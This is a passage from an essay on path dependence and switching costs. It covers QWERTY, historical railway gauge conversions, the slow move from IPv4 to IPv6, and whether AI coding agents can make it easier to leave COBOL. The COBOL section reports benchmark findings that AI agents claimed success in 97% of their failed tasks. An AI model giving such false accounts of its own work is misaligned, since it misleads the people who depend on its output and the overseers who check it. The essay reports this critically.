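Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment in Norway and got almost the same result. They then changed one payoff. Each group had two types of player, like buyers and sellers, and a player now earned far more on the worse platform if they were the only one of their type there and both players of the other type were there too. In one version with this change, the better platform's share fell below 30% in the final ten periods. Heggedal and Helland do not regard this as a QWERTY outcome, because the groups did not settle on the worse platform either. About 27% of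 players changed their choice from one period to the next, against 4% with the original payoffs. They also found that an early monopoly for the worse platform made players about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one later, although this effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

The players in the experiment differed from typists in ways that matter for David's argument. They knew all the payoffs, so they could see which platform was better. Each dealt with only three other people rather than thousands of offices and schools. Most importantly, they had nothing to relearn. A player who moved too early lost a few points and could move back in the next period, whereas Strong's typists needed over 100 hours to regain their old speed. The experiment therefore omits David's third condition, the investment in skill. It shows that small, well-informed groups can often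 overcome a coordination problem when a mistaken move loses little and is easy to reverse.

### From typewriters to touchscreens

The mechanical reasons for QWERTY disappeared long ago. IBM's "golf ball" typewriter of 1961 had no typebars to jam. In the 1980s, the Apple IIc came with a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis take the low use of Dvorak on computers as further evidence that it offers little advantage. But such a switch removes only the cost of the equipment, and typists still have to learn the new key positions.

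A phone's keyboard is just an image on a screen, and one person's choice of layout doesn't affect anyone else. Designers have proposed alternatives such as KALQ, a thumb-typing layout that Simanaitis Says (2025) presents as a modern competitor to QWERTY. The network effect between trained typists and offices with matching machines has largely gone, so QWERTY probably persists on phones mainly because of switching costs and social learning. A buyer who already knows roughly where the letters are can use a new phone immediately, which gives manufacturers good reason to make QWERTY the default. Children, who have no old habit to protect, then learn it from the devices around them.

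AI dictation could make QWERTY less important even if no other layout replaces it, because people who can already speak need little retraining. Many people may still prefer to type in a shared office or when editing, so better speech recognition alone doesn't show that QWERTY is becoming less important. Dictation could even make QWERTY harder to replace on the keyboards that remain. Someone who dictates half of what she used to type would need twice as long to recover the time spent learning a better layout.

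## How railway gauges were replaced

Railway companies and governments have several times replaced an established track gauge, the distance between a line's two rails, whereas nobody has moved a whole country off QWERTY. In 1886, companies in the southern United States converted about 13,000 miles of track in two days. Australia's governments have argued over a common gauge for more than a century, and the country still has three. An ordinary train cannot continue past a break of gauge, the place where two gauges meet, so workers have to move the goods to another train or change the wheels.

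### Why regions chose different widths

The most common gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, comes from coal lines near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked there, and he kept their width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway of 1830, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. According to *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001), Stephenson gave no particular thought to which width was best. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same railway. Stephenson's pupils took his gauge to other regions, and other engineers copied it as best practice. By 2000, about 58% of the world's railways used it. Most railway engineers would prefer a somewhat wider gauge, but they don't think the loss is great. The differences in gauge between regions caused more expense.

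From the mid-1830s, some engineers wanted more room for powerful locomotives. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, west of London, and the Netherlands, Russia and Spain also chose broad gauges. By the 1860s designers had solved the main locomotive problems, and builders in mountainous country began to prefer narrow gauges, which allow sharper curves. Ohio's gauge was 4 feet 10 inches because a railway happened to buy a surplus locomotive built for that gauge. Puffert rejects the common belief that Russia chose its gauge to hinder invaders. Most early builders saw little reason to match a railway hundreds of miles away because they expected their lines to serve local traffic.

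To explain why regions then kept their gauges, Puffert extended Arthur's model to a map. His simulated continent has 256 local lines. They open one at a time, and a broad or narrow gauge is chosen for each. A line gains 1 unit for each neighbour with the same gauge and 0.08 units for each line in the connected network it joins. Once all the lines are open, any of them can convert at a cost of 10 units.

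One run produced a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two narrow-gauge networks of 15 and 81. All 15 lines in the smallest network converted, because the larger network was worth about 11.6 units more to each of them (0.08 × 145). One line from the other narrow-gauge network followed, and the remaining 80 did not convert. Apart from the effect of immediate neighbours, each of the 80 would have gained only about 7.7 units by converting alone (0.08 × 96). If all 80 had converted together, each would have gained about 14.1 (0.08 × 176), because it would have joined the larger network and stayed connected to the other 79.

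Over 1,600 runs, 79% ended with a single gauge. When Puffert raised the cost of conversion by half, only 47% did.

### The southern United States in 1886

By the 1860s North America had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. Puffert's article *Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways* describes how railway companies removed most of these differences through payments and takeovers. In 1866, for example, two American railways paid much of the cost of a third rail on a Canadian line between their networks. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio in 1869 and narrowed their track.

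The South kept its 5-foot gauge the longest. At its borders, steam hoists lifted each car so that workers could exchange its wheel sets. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) reports that this cost the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific railway $33,355 in 1885, or 21% of its net income. The figure excludes delays and lost business. Cars on exchanged wheels also had to run slowly because they could tip over on curves.

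Two large railways linking the South to the Midwest, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, converted on their own in 1881 and 1885. This put competing routes at a disadvantage and created new breaks of gauge inside the South. Most of the remaining companies belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates and divided traffic among its members. At its convention in July 1885, they agreed to convert the following year. In February 1886 they set the dates, 31 May and 1 June, and chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad. Trains could pass between this and the standard gauge because they differed by only half an inch.

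A participant described the preparations in Scientific American Supplement's *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 2*. Mechanics altered locomotives and cars in advance, heating the metal tyres of locomotive wheels with burning kerosene until they could shift them and bending the brake hangers to fit. Track workers trimmed the wooden ties and pulled out about two of every three spikes on the inner side of the rail to be moved. They then drove new spikes 3 inches further in, so that on the day of the change they only had to pull the remaining spikes, push the rail across and fasten it. On 20 April the writer's company tried the method on 100 miles of quiet track in Alabama, while managers from its other divisions watched.

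*The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3* describes how the work was done. Railways first cleared their lines of freight and gathered the cars at a few large stations. Work generally began at 3:30 in the morning. In the Alabama trial, each section of about eight miles had 24 to 26 men, including six to pull spikes, four to move the rail and twelve to drive spikes. One gang converted five miles in 5 hours and 10 minutes. A train whose wheels had already been altered then ran over the new track before any other traffic did. Every man received $1.50 whether he finished early or late. Some railways offered prizes for speed, but this tempted men to leave out spikes.

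The operation took about 36 hours. Companies converted over 13,000 miles of track on the two main dates and another 1,500 miles of branches and sidings within a few days of them. Passenger trains on some lines were running again by late morning, although freight stopped for about three days. The share of southern track compatible with the standard gauge rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

Gross estimates the total cost of converting the tracks and trains at $1.2 million or more. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific spent about 1.6 times as much on converting as breaks of gauge had directly cost it each year, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years.

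### Who kept the gains

Gross studied what happened next using the cartel's records of shipments on 52 routes, from four northern ports to 13 southern destinations. He compared railways with steamships, which had never faced a break of gauge. He also compared short routes with long ones, because changing wheels is a larger share of the cost of a short journey.

On the shorter routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest routes it did not change significantly. Total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, so the railways mainly took business from the steamships. Shippers got faster service, but prices did not fall. The cartel's rate tables, available for 36 of the routes, show almost no price changes between March 1886 and July 1887, and the few changes were small increases.

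Investors expected the railways to profit. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, which ran across the southern border, had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the movement of other railway shares. Gross found no such rise for railways in the interior. The records stop in 1890, however, and lower transport costs may have taken longer than that to increase trade.

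Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible in two ways. It gave the companies a place to agree on a date, and its fixed prices let them recover their costs, whereas free competition would have forced them to pass the savings on to shippers. The evidence for the first point is stronger. The Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio converted outside the cartel, and Gross accepts that the rest of the South might eventually have converted without one, though perhaps later and more slowly.

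### Where conversion took decades

Britain's broad gauge lasted until 1892. Parliament investigated the breaks of gauge in 1845 and then restricted the spread of Brunel's 7-foot gauge, but it did not make the Great Western remove its existing track. The company later absorbed many standard-gauge lines, so it bore the costs of both gauges itself. It laid a third rail on its main routes so trains of either gauge could use them, and converted in stages from 1868. The work was harder than in the American South, where crews could slide a rail along the wooden ties beneath it, because most Great Western rails lay on long timbers buried in the ground.

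In Australia, disputes over who should pay delayed the move to a common gauge. New South Wales chose 5 feet 3 inches in the early 1850s and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then appointed a new chief engineer and changed to the standard gauge, after Victoria had already ordered equipment. Victoria appealed to the British colonial administration, which refused to intervene. While the governments argued, the estimated cost of fixing the mismatch rose from at most £20,000 in 1853 to £12.1 million in 1913. The state capitals got a national network of standard-gauge routes only between 1957 and 1982, with federal sponsorship.

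India had fewer disputes of this kind because one state railway owned almost the whole network. In 1992 it began Project Unigauge, which replaces narrower track with the Indian broad gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Most of the network is now broad gauge, but the work has taken more than three decades even with one owner.

Spain has never converted its main network. The difference in gauge mattered little while Spain traded mostly by other routes, and by the time it joined the European Community in 1986, the network was large. In 2001, Puffert gave an estimate of $5 billion for converting it. At that time, whenever Spain renewed old track, it laid ties that could hold rails at either width. It had also built its high-speed lines to the standard gauge so that they could eventually connect to France, but this created a break of gauge between Spain's own cities.

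### Converters and the pressure to change

Gateways make differences in gauge easier to live with. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* says that American wheel-changing systems could refit eight to ten cars an hour, which was still slow and expensive. The Grand Trunk Railway in Canada tried cars with adjustable wheels from 1869, but they worked badly, and it began converting its track in 1872. Spanish engineers had more success a century later with Talgo trains, which roll slowly through a short installation that unlocks the wheels, slides them to the other width and locks them again. Passengers stay in their seats, so converting the track would gain them little.

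A gateway can also help a railway leave its old gauge. The Erie Railroad in New York finished laying a third rail along its main line in 1878. More than 20 companies with branches off that line could then convert when it suited them and keep their old locomotives running until they wore out. A gateway's effect depends on whether it is a permanent substitute for conversion or a way to spread the cost of converting. The same question arises with software translators between internet protocols.

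### How security reopened the question

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine inherited the Soviet gauge of 1,520 millimetres, 85 millimetres wider than standard gauge. Finland has almost the same gauge, a legacy of Russian rule. For decades after 1991 these countries had little commercial reason to convert. Much of their rail freight moved to or from Russia and its neighbours on the same gauge, and transfer stations handled the traffic that continued west.

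Rail Baltica, a new standard-gauge line of about 870 kilometres from Tallinn to the Polish border, began as a project for trade and European integration. In 2024 auditors from the three Baltic states warned that it could cost about €24 billion, roughly four times the 2017 estimate. The governments aim to open a reduced first version by 2030, with the European Union paying much of the cost. In September 2025 Ukraine opened 22 kilometres of standard-gauge track between Uzhhorod and Chop, on its western border. Finland's transport minister announced plans in May 2025 to begin converting track to standard gauge in the north, near Sweden. The government intended to decide by mid-2027, and construction would not start until about 2032.

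Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 removed much of the commercial value of a compatible rail connection to Russia and made it look like a military risk. Governments also wanted to move troops and heavy equipment quickly from western Europe, and a day's delay at the border matters far more for a tank than for a load of timber. Freight charges could never have paid for faster military transport, but defence gave governments and the EU a reason to spend public money on it.

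So far, security concerns have mostly led governments to add standard-gauge lines beside the old network. Replacing the network is harder. Earlier conversions suggest that having few owners is not enough, since 14 major southern railways reached an agreement that a few Australian governments could not. The owners also need a way to share the cost, which Puffert found happened most often when one company or government took over the others. Converting on a shared date matters most when a half-converted network would work worse than the old one. The Great Western could take 24 years to convert because its mixed track carried trains of both gauges.

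Finland has one state-owned rail network and now a strong outside reason to change its gauge. But most of its trains never leave the country, and a conversion starting at the Swedish border would at first move the break of gauge inland. The government would have to pay for years of work before most Finnish traffic benefited.

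## Why IPv4 is still in use beside IPv6

Internet engineers standardised version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6) in 1995 to replace the address system of version 4 (IPv4), but roughly half of users still rely on IPv4. As with Spain's railways, good workarounds have made the old standard easier to keep.

### Two incompatible kinds of address

An internet address is a number that tells the network where to deliver a packet, a small chunk of data. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. People usually write them as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 192.0.2.17.

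IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, changed little else from IPv4. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes IPv6 in *How We Measure* (2025) as the same protocol with larger addresses and no new functions.

Even this modest change made the two protocols incompatible. An IPv4 packet has 32 bits each for the sender's and recipient's addresses, which is too few for a 128-bit IPv6 address. A computer that uses only IPv4 therefore cannot exchange packets directly with one that uses only IPv6.

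APNIC (2012) described two ways to move from IPv4 to IPv6. Everyone could switch protocols on the same day, as the southern American railways did with their change, or the two protocols could run in parallel. Engineers chose the second. Every computer and network would first run both protocols, which is called dual stack, and operators would turn off IPv4 once everyone had IPv6. For this to work, the transition had to finish before the IPv4 addresses ran out.

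### From the first shortage to half of users

By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and engineers expected one important class of addresses to run out by 1994. They postponed the shortage by handing out blocks closer to the size each network needed. Network companies then spent their money on growth instead of IPv6. Huston (2025) recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* that in the early 1990s nobody could imagine the transition taking more than five years.

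The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, when hardly anyone used IPv6. Huston's *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024) explains that early tools for carrying IPv6 packets across IPv4 networks had given IPv6 a bad reputation. Connections failed 20 to 30% of the time with 6to4 and about 40% of the time with Teredo. IPv6 adoption grew faster with 4G mobile networks, which could run both protocols at no extra cost. It rose from 0.5% of users in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

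Google's figure for IPv6 use first passed 50% on 28 March 2026 (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, Internet Society, 2026). It was just under 51% on 17 October 2026, up from about 33% on the same date in 2020, according to Engadget's *The internet needs IPv6 and so does your home network*. Other organisations get lower figures, partly because they measure different things.

| Measured by | What the figure counts | 2026 figure |
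|---|---|---|
| Google | Users who reach Google's services over IPv6 | just under 51% |
| APNIC | Users who can load something available only over IPv6 | 42% |
| Cloudflare | Traffic across its network | about 40% |
| Seattle Internet Exchange | Traffic that networks hand to each other there | about 10% |

APNIC runs its test through online advertisements, which it shows 25 to 30 million times a day. It weights each country by its number of internet users, so India and China count for much more than small countries. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) suggests that this weighting explains most of the gap between its figure and Google's, and that the true figure probably lies between the two. The Cloudflare figure comes from Jacobs's *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time*.

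The network engineer Randy Bush pointed to the Seattle exchange in a mailing-list post, *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), and objected that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube. But exchange figures are also biased, because large content companies, which mostly support IPv6, keep copies of their files inside internet providers' networks. A popular video may cross an exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers.

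The differences between countries are much larger. In Google's data, IPv6 use is 87% in France, 55% in the United States and just over 6% in China, although Google reaches few people in China. The Internet Society reports a lower figure for France, 73%, along with 72% for India, 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt.

### How many devices share one address

Network address translation, or NAT, let the internet keep growing without new IPv4 addresses. Most home routers do it. A household might have one public address, 203.0.113.5, while its router gives the laptop the private address 192.168.1.10 and the phone 192.168.1.11. Private addresses work only inside the home, so millions of other homes can use the same ones. Each packet also carries port numbers, which computers use to tell connections apart.

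1. The laptop sends a request to a website from its private address, using port 50000.
2. The router replaces these details with the public address and a free port, say 40001, and records the change in a table.
3. The website sends its reply to 203.0.113.5, port 40001.
4. The router finds 40001 in its table, puts back the laptop's address and port, and passes on the reply.

If the phone contacts the same website at the same moment, the router gives it port 40002, and the replies don't get mixed up.

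Port numbers have 16 bits, so each address has 65,536 of them. Many internet providers divide these among groups of customers who share one public address, using another layer of translation called carrier-grade NAT. A provider that set aside 1,000 ports for each household could serve about 65 households with one address. Websites share addresses too, because a browser sends the site's name when it opens an encrypted connection. Huston estimated in 2024 that about 20 billion devices were using some 3 billion IPv4 addresses, or roughly seven devices per address.

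NAT works less well for connections that start from outside, because the router's table has no entry showing which device should receive them. In 2013 the research consortium CableLabs and several internet providers tested everyday applications behind carrier-grade NAT. Web browsing and Netflix worked well, but direct connections between Xbox consoles failed when both players shared a public address.

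A provider could install NAT alone and benefit immediately, whereas IPv6 was of little use until websites and other networks had it too. NAT prolongs IPv4 by letting the same addresses serve more people, but it doesn't connect the old standard to the new one, as the adjustable wheels on Talgo trains do for different track gauges. Running both protocols, known as dual stack, also reduces demand on IPv4, because a phone that loads a site over IPv6 uses none of the provider's shared IPv4 ports. Each network that adopts IPv6 therefore makes it easier for other networks to delay adopting it.

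Companies such as Cloudflare also run gateways between the protocols, which can receive visitors over IPv6 and pass their requests to a server that has only IPv4. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters, such as these gateways, and multi-homing (taking part in two networks at once, as dual stack allows) together as one of four ways to make products compatible. Neither requires anyone to give up the old standard, and a website owner whose server everyone can already reach through a gateway has little reason to change it.

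### What an address costs

Network operators that need more IPv4 addresses now mostly buy them from others, and the price is a rough measure of the shortage. *What happened to IP Addresses in 2024?* (Huston, 2025) reports that the price doubled during 2021, peaked at the start of 2022 and then fell by 35%. In 2024 an address usually sold for $30 to $40. By late 2025 the average had fallen to $22, according to CircleID, an internet industry site.

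CircleID's *IPv4 Market in H1 2026* gives an average price of $20.04 per address. It also estimates that the 5.0 million addresses sold for a total of $58.5 million, or under $12 each. Large blocks sold for less per address, so the higher figure probably comes from giving every sale equal weight regardless of size.

At $20, an address shared by 65 households costs a provider about 31 cents per household, so the purchase price gives the provider little reason to adopt IPv6. Huston took the stable prices of 2024 as a sign that buyers were no longer paying extra because of scarcity. But prices have fallen since then, which could also mean that buyers expect to need IPv4 for fewer years. The price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

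Renting an IPv4 address can cost much more than buying one. Since 2024 Amazon has charged its cloud customers $0.005 an hour for each address, or about $44 a year, which is more than twice the purchase price. This charge gives customers a reason to use IPv6 even while the market price of IPv4 addresses falls.

### Why each firm waits for the other

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a shared standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this can happen when firms have incomplete information, and they called it excess inertia. It cannot happen when firms have complete information and the same preferences.

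Suppose an internet provider and a web company both use an old standard. Each would gain 2 if they both switched, but a firm that switched alone would lose 5. The provider doesn't know whether the web company likes the new standard enough to follow, and guesses that the chance is 50%. Its expected result from going first is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, so it waits. The web company makes the same calculation and waits too. Either firm would need to be more than about 71% sure that the other would follow before it went first. In this example, they could solve the problem by telling each other what they want, since neither would gain by lying.

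Difficulty coordinating partly explains why IPv4 is still in use. Thousands of separately owned networks had to guess at each other's plans, and for years software developers, equipment makers and internet providers each had little reason to adopt IPv6 before the others. But a lack of communication was hardly the main problem, because engineers had been publicly urging everyone to adopt IPv6 since the 1990s. Operating system makers eventually supported it first, and most providers still didn't follow.

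A later model fits better. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when many people already use the old standard and the change must be gradual, early adopters face a disproportionate share of the difficulties caused by incompatibility. The first providers to offer IPv6 had to solve new technical problems with their suppliers, and their customers could then reach few websites over it.

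However, their theory also allows for excess momentum, a rush to the new standard that strands people on the old one. Dual stack largely prevents this, because a network that adopts IPv6 also keeps IPv4, so it and the networks that haven't adopted IPv6 can still reach each other. In the two-firm example, the second firm switches because it would otherwise lose its partner, whereas a network on the internet can usually stay on IPv4 without losing anything.

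The example also assumes that both firms would gain by switching. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and NAT relieved much of the address shortage that IPv6 was meant to solve. An established company with plenty of IPv4 addresses may therefore have been right to wait, even if it could have counted on everyone else to switch. New companies had more to gain because they had few IPv4 addresses and little old equipment. India's Reliance Jio, for example, built its mobile network largely on IPv6.

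### Does the transition need to finish?

In his 2024 article for APNIC, Huston fitted a straight line to IPv6 adoption since 2020 and projected that it would reach 100% in late 2045. Google's figures for IPv6 adoption rose by about 18 percentage points in six years, and at that rate the remaining 49 points would take until about 2043. Both dates could be too early, because the last networks may be the slowest to adopt IPv6.

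More broadly, Huston argues that the transition may never need to finish. IPv6 was supposed to give every device its own address again, but he asks why this should be restored if the internet can work without it for 30 years. Large companies now keep copies of websites and videos close to users, and they identify services by name instead of by address. Most people use their devices to reach such services and rarely need to connect directly to each other's devices. He thinks this change helps explain why IPv6 adoption in the United States had barely grown since mid-2019.

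Advocates of IPv6 reply that IPv4 is more complicated and expensive than it looks. APNIC's 2026 article argues that slow adoption doesn't show failure, because companies want to get full use out of equipment they have already paid for. It also argues that managing layers of NAT is about as complicated as running the alternatives. Some advocates add that IPv6 is faster. Jacobs cites tests in which Facebook measured a gain of 10 to 15%, but APNIC's own measurements show little difference in delay across much of the world.

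Readers of Huston's article raised the stronger objection that IPv4 works mainly for the web and for large companies. Software that connects people directly has to work around NAT, and a website that blocks one abusive user may also block everyone who shares that user's address. Huston largely accepted this in his replies. He regretted how centralised the internet had become, but said nobody was in charge of it and he saw no clear way back. These are real problems, but many of them affect people who don't decide which protocol a network runs.

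IPv4 is also still necessary for ordinary browsing. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) found that over 40% of top websites supported IPv6 for their main address, but few supported it for everything on the page. A visitor with only IPv6 might therefore see a page without some of its images. The study also found much higher adoption on cloud platforms that turn IPv6 on by default, so a few large companies could probably speed up the transition by doing the same.

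### Whether coexistence is lock-in

In Arthur's model, lock-in means that newcomers stop choosing the losing technology. IPv4 has not locked out IPv6 in this sense, since some of the largest new networks run mainly on IPv6. But the need to support IPv4 has persisted. A website that dropped IPv4 today could lose nearly half its visitors, while one that never added IPv6 would lose almost none, because networks with IPv6 nearly always provide a way to reach IPv4 sites too. No authority enforces this need, so compatibility with IPv4 is a case of soft lock-in, even though IPv4 is not locked in as the only standard.

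IPv4 does not yet meet the stricter definition of lock-in from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, because its long-run outcome remains uncertain. It could fade away in the 2040s or stay in use indefinitely behind translators. Dropping IPv4 becomes less harmful as more networks add IPv6. Once 95% of users have IPv6, a website without IPv4 would lose at most about 5% of its visitors, and a small site might accept that to avoid paying $44 a year for an address.

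## Whether AI makes old software such as COBOL easier to leave

COBOL is a programming language for business records, created in 1959. Banks, insurers and governments still run many of their central systems on it, mostly on mainframes, which are large IBM computers built to process huge numbers of transactions without stopping. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) estimates that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e COBOL*, OpenAI gives the same figure and says COBOL also handles 80% of card payments in shops and runs over 40% of online banking systems. Both companies sell AI models that can translate COBOL, so they gain if the problem looks large.

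Unlike a network that wants to leave IPv4, a bank can decide alone to leave COBOL and keep the savings, because its customers never see the language and other banks don't have to change with it. It stays almost entirely because of switching costs. The main network effect is in the labour market, and it now works against COBOL. As fewer employers use the language, fewer programmers learn it, and the remaining employers find it harder to hire. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) reports that 47% of organisations cannot fill their COBOL jobs and that 92% of COBOL developers plan to retire by 2030. Cognition sells Devin, an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results).

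### What makes a COBOL system hard to replace

An old program is often the only record of the rules it applies. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates the deductible on an insurance claim. It combines the terms of the policy, the share that another insurer owes and various regulatory thresholds, and these rules are not written down anywhere else. Most of the people who knew the reasons for them have retired. Anthropic argues that modernisation stalled for years because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it.

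Data formats are another obstacle. COBOL programs typically exchange fixed-length records, in which a number's position determines its meaning. One program in Legacy-Bench calculates what railways owe each other for borrowed cars. It writes records of exactly 52 or 44 bytes in a character code used on mainframes. Amounts are in packed decimal, which fits two digits into most bytes. If a new version of the program leaves out one byte, the next program may reject the record or misread everything after the gap.

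Translating COBOL into another language can change the results of even simple arithmetic. COBOL drops surplus decimal places unless the programmer asks for rounding, so $10.019 becomes $10.01, whereas a Java version that rounds would give $10.02. If a bank made a million such calculations a month, about half would differ by a cent, and its books would be off by roughly $5,000 without either version reporting an error.

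A mainframe does a lot of work outside the COBOL code. A specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Can COBOL'ers collab with Claude Code?* (2026) says a replacement also needs ways to handle heavy loads, recover from failures, encrypt data and connect to other systems.

All this has to happen while the system keeps running. The southern American railways could stop freight for about three days while they moved their rails, but a bank can hardly stop payments for that long. According to ITdaily's *Anthropic*, many organisations have kept their mainframes as the safer choice, because they depend on a handful of experts and a small error can damage critical infrastructure.

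COBOL has stayed in use even though automatic translators have existed for decades. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told Fortune (2023) that they turn tangled COBOL into equally tangled Java. The program is then in a modern language but is still hard to change. Matt Brasier, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that modernising COBOL had been technically solved for a while, and that the real problem was its high cost and low return. The two views are compatible, because even a cheap translation brings little return if the result is hard to maintain.

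### Anthropic's claim and IBM's reply

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, could do much of the slow investigation that precedes a migration, such as finding which programs depend on each other. Companies could then modernise a COBOL system in quarters instead of years, according to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their largest one-day fall since October 2000, as Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) reported. That brought their loss since the start of February to over 26%, so they had already fallen about 15% before the announcement. The fall shows that investors feared for IBM's business, but it is not evidence that any bank could leave its mainframe sooner.

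IBM replied that "decades of hardware-software integration cannot be replicated by moving code", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*. IBM sells mainframes, so it has as much interest in this answer as Anthropic has in its claim. Still, a company can leave COBOL without leaving the mainframe, by translating its code into Java and running the Java on the same machine. IBM has its own AI tool for this translation, and it loses little if customers stay on its mainframes. Other companies run COBOL on ordinary Windows or Linux computers, where IBM's objection about hardware hardly applies. VentureBeat considers Claude Code's abilities useful to these companies.

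Other firms, including Amazon and Google, already offered AI tools for COBOL migration. The consultancy Thoughtworks wrote in *Claude Code and COBOL modernization* that it had spent 18 months on such work.

### How well AI agents handle COBOL

Early models could barely write COBOL. COBOLEval, a test from 2024, consists of 146 short problems adapted from a Python test. Silicon's *Quel LLM pour coder en cobol ?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 8.9% of them, and that fewer than half of its programs compiled (could be converted from source code into a runnable program).

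Legacy-Bench, which the company Factory published in April 2026, has harder tasks. Agents have to fix, extend or migrate programs in six families of old languages, and COBOL makes up 46% of the benchmark. The 12 combinations of model and agent passed between 16.9% and 42.5% of tasks, although the same models scored over 70% on two widely used tests of modern programming. Agents succeeded about twice as often at fixing bugs as at adding new functions, and only about half as often at migration as at adding functions. Migrating COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked.

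In 97% of the failures, the agent reported that it had solved the task. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made later totals wrong, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. A faulty Java program often stops with an error message that helps the agent find the fault, whereas the payroll program ran to the end and printed a plausible number. If the 97% also held for the best combination, its claims of success would have been right only about 43% of the time, so a bank would have to check all the work.

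Factory sells an agent called Droid and reports that it did better than rival agents running the same models. The tasks only approximate some features of real mainframes, so results at a bank could have been worse. But the models date from early 2026, and newer ones do much better.

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests how well newer models translate 40 programs. Thirty are modern programs, each translated into four other languages, and ten are COBOL programs translated into Java. A model's score is the share of hidden tests that its translations pass. In the results of 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. According to Vals AI's commentary, parts of which seem to predate the newest models in the table, only Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced any of the modern programs, and it did so in just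 6 of 120 translations.

Vals AI doesn't list COBOL results separately, but COBOL counts for a quarter of the overall score, so a model's COBOL score is four times its overall score minus three times its average on the modern programs. By this calculation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the older GPT 5.5 both scored about 70% on COBOL, though Sonnet averaged 69.8% on the modern programs and GPT only 36.9%. More than 20 models scored within 0.2 points of 70%. Models of such different ability are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. They may all have solved seven of the ten COBOL programs, with something in the tests making the other three impossible to pass.

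Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that uses revised tests and different agent software. The notice of the change in *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* gives new scores of 86.88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.01% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.58% for GPT-6 Astra. Removing a 70% ceiling on the COBOL part could add at most 7.5 points to an overall score, so more than half of Sonnet's 17-point rise must have come from other changes.

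On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported the highest COBOL score, in its own test. Models had to migrate COBOL programs to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing what the programs did. GPT-6.1 Sol was 97.9% accurate at high reasoning effort and 86.6% at low effort, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 增强 AI 模型攻克冷门编程语言，COBOL 迁移准确率飙至 97.9%*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached 5.4%, and the newer model cost 39% less at low effort.

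OpenAI counts a migration as successful only if all tests pass. A failure rate of 2.1% would still leave about 210 faulty programs in a system of 10,000, and somebody would have to find them. OpenAI says production use requires expert review and testing against the system's own business rules. It also designed the test, after working to improve its models' COBOL skills. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.4% on this test but about 70% on the COBOL part of Vals AI's test, so results depend heavily on the choice of programs and the scoring. I therefore take the 97.9% as a sign of rapid progress rather than the success rate a bank should expect.

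### Why a well-tested program is an easier case

AI has already helped move at least one large program to another language quickly. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), he reported that 535,496 lines were ported in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so this report too comes from an interested party.

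Bun had extensive tests, so an agent could run them to check whether it had broken anything, much as an error message helps it fix a Java program. Bun's designer was still there to answer questions. The tool also runs on an ordinary laptop, and a developer who finds a fault in the new version can go back to the old one. A bank's COBOL system usually lacks most of these advantages. If a new version pays out the wrong amounts for a week, the bank can reinstall the old program but still has to recover the money.

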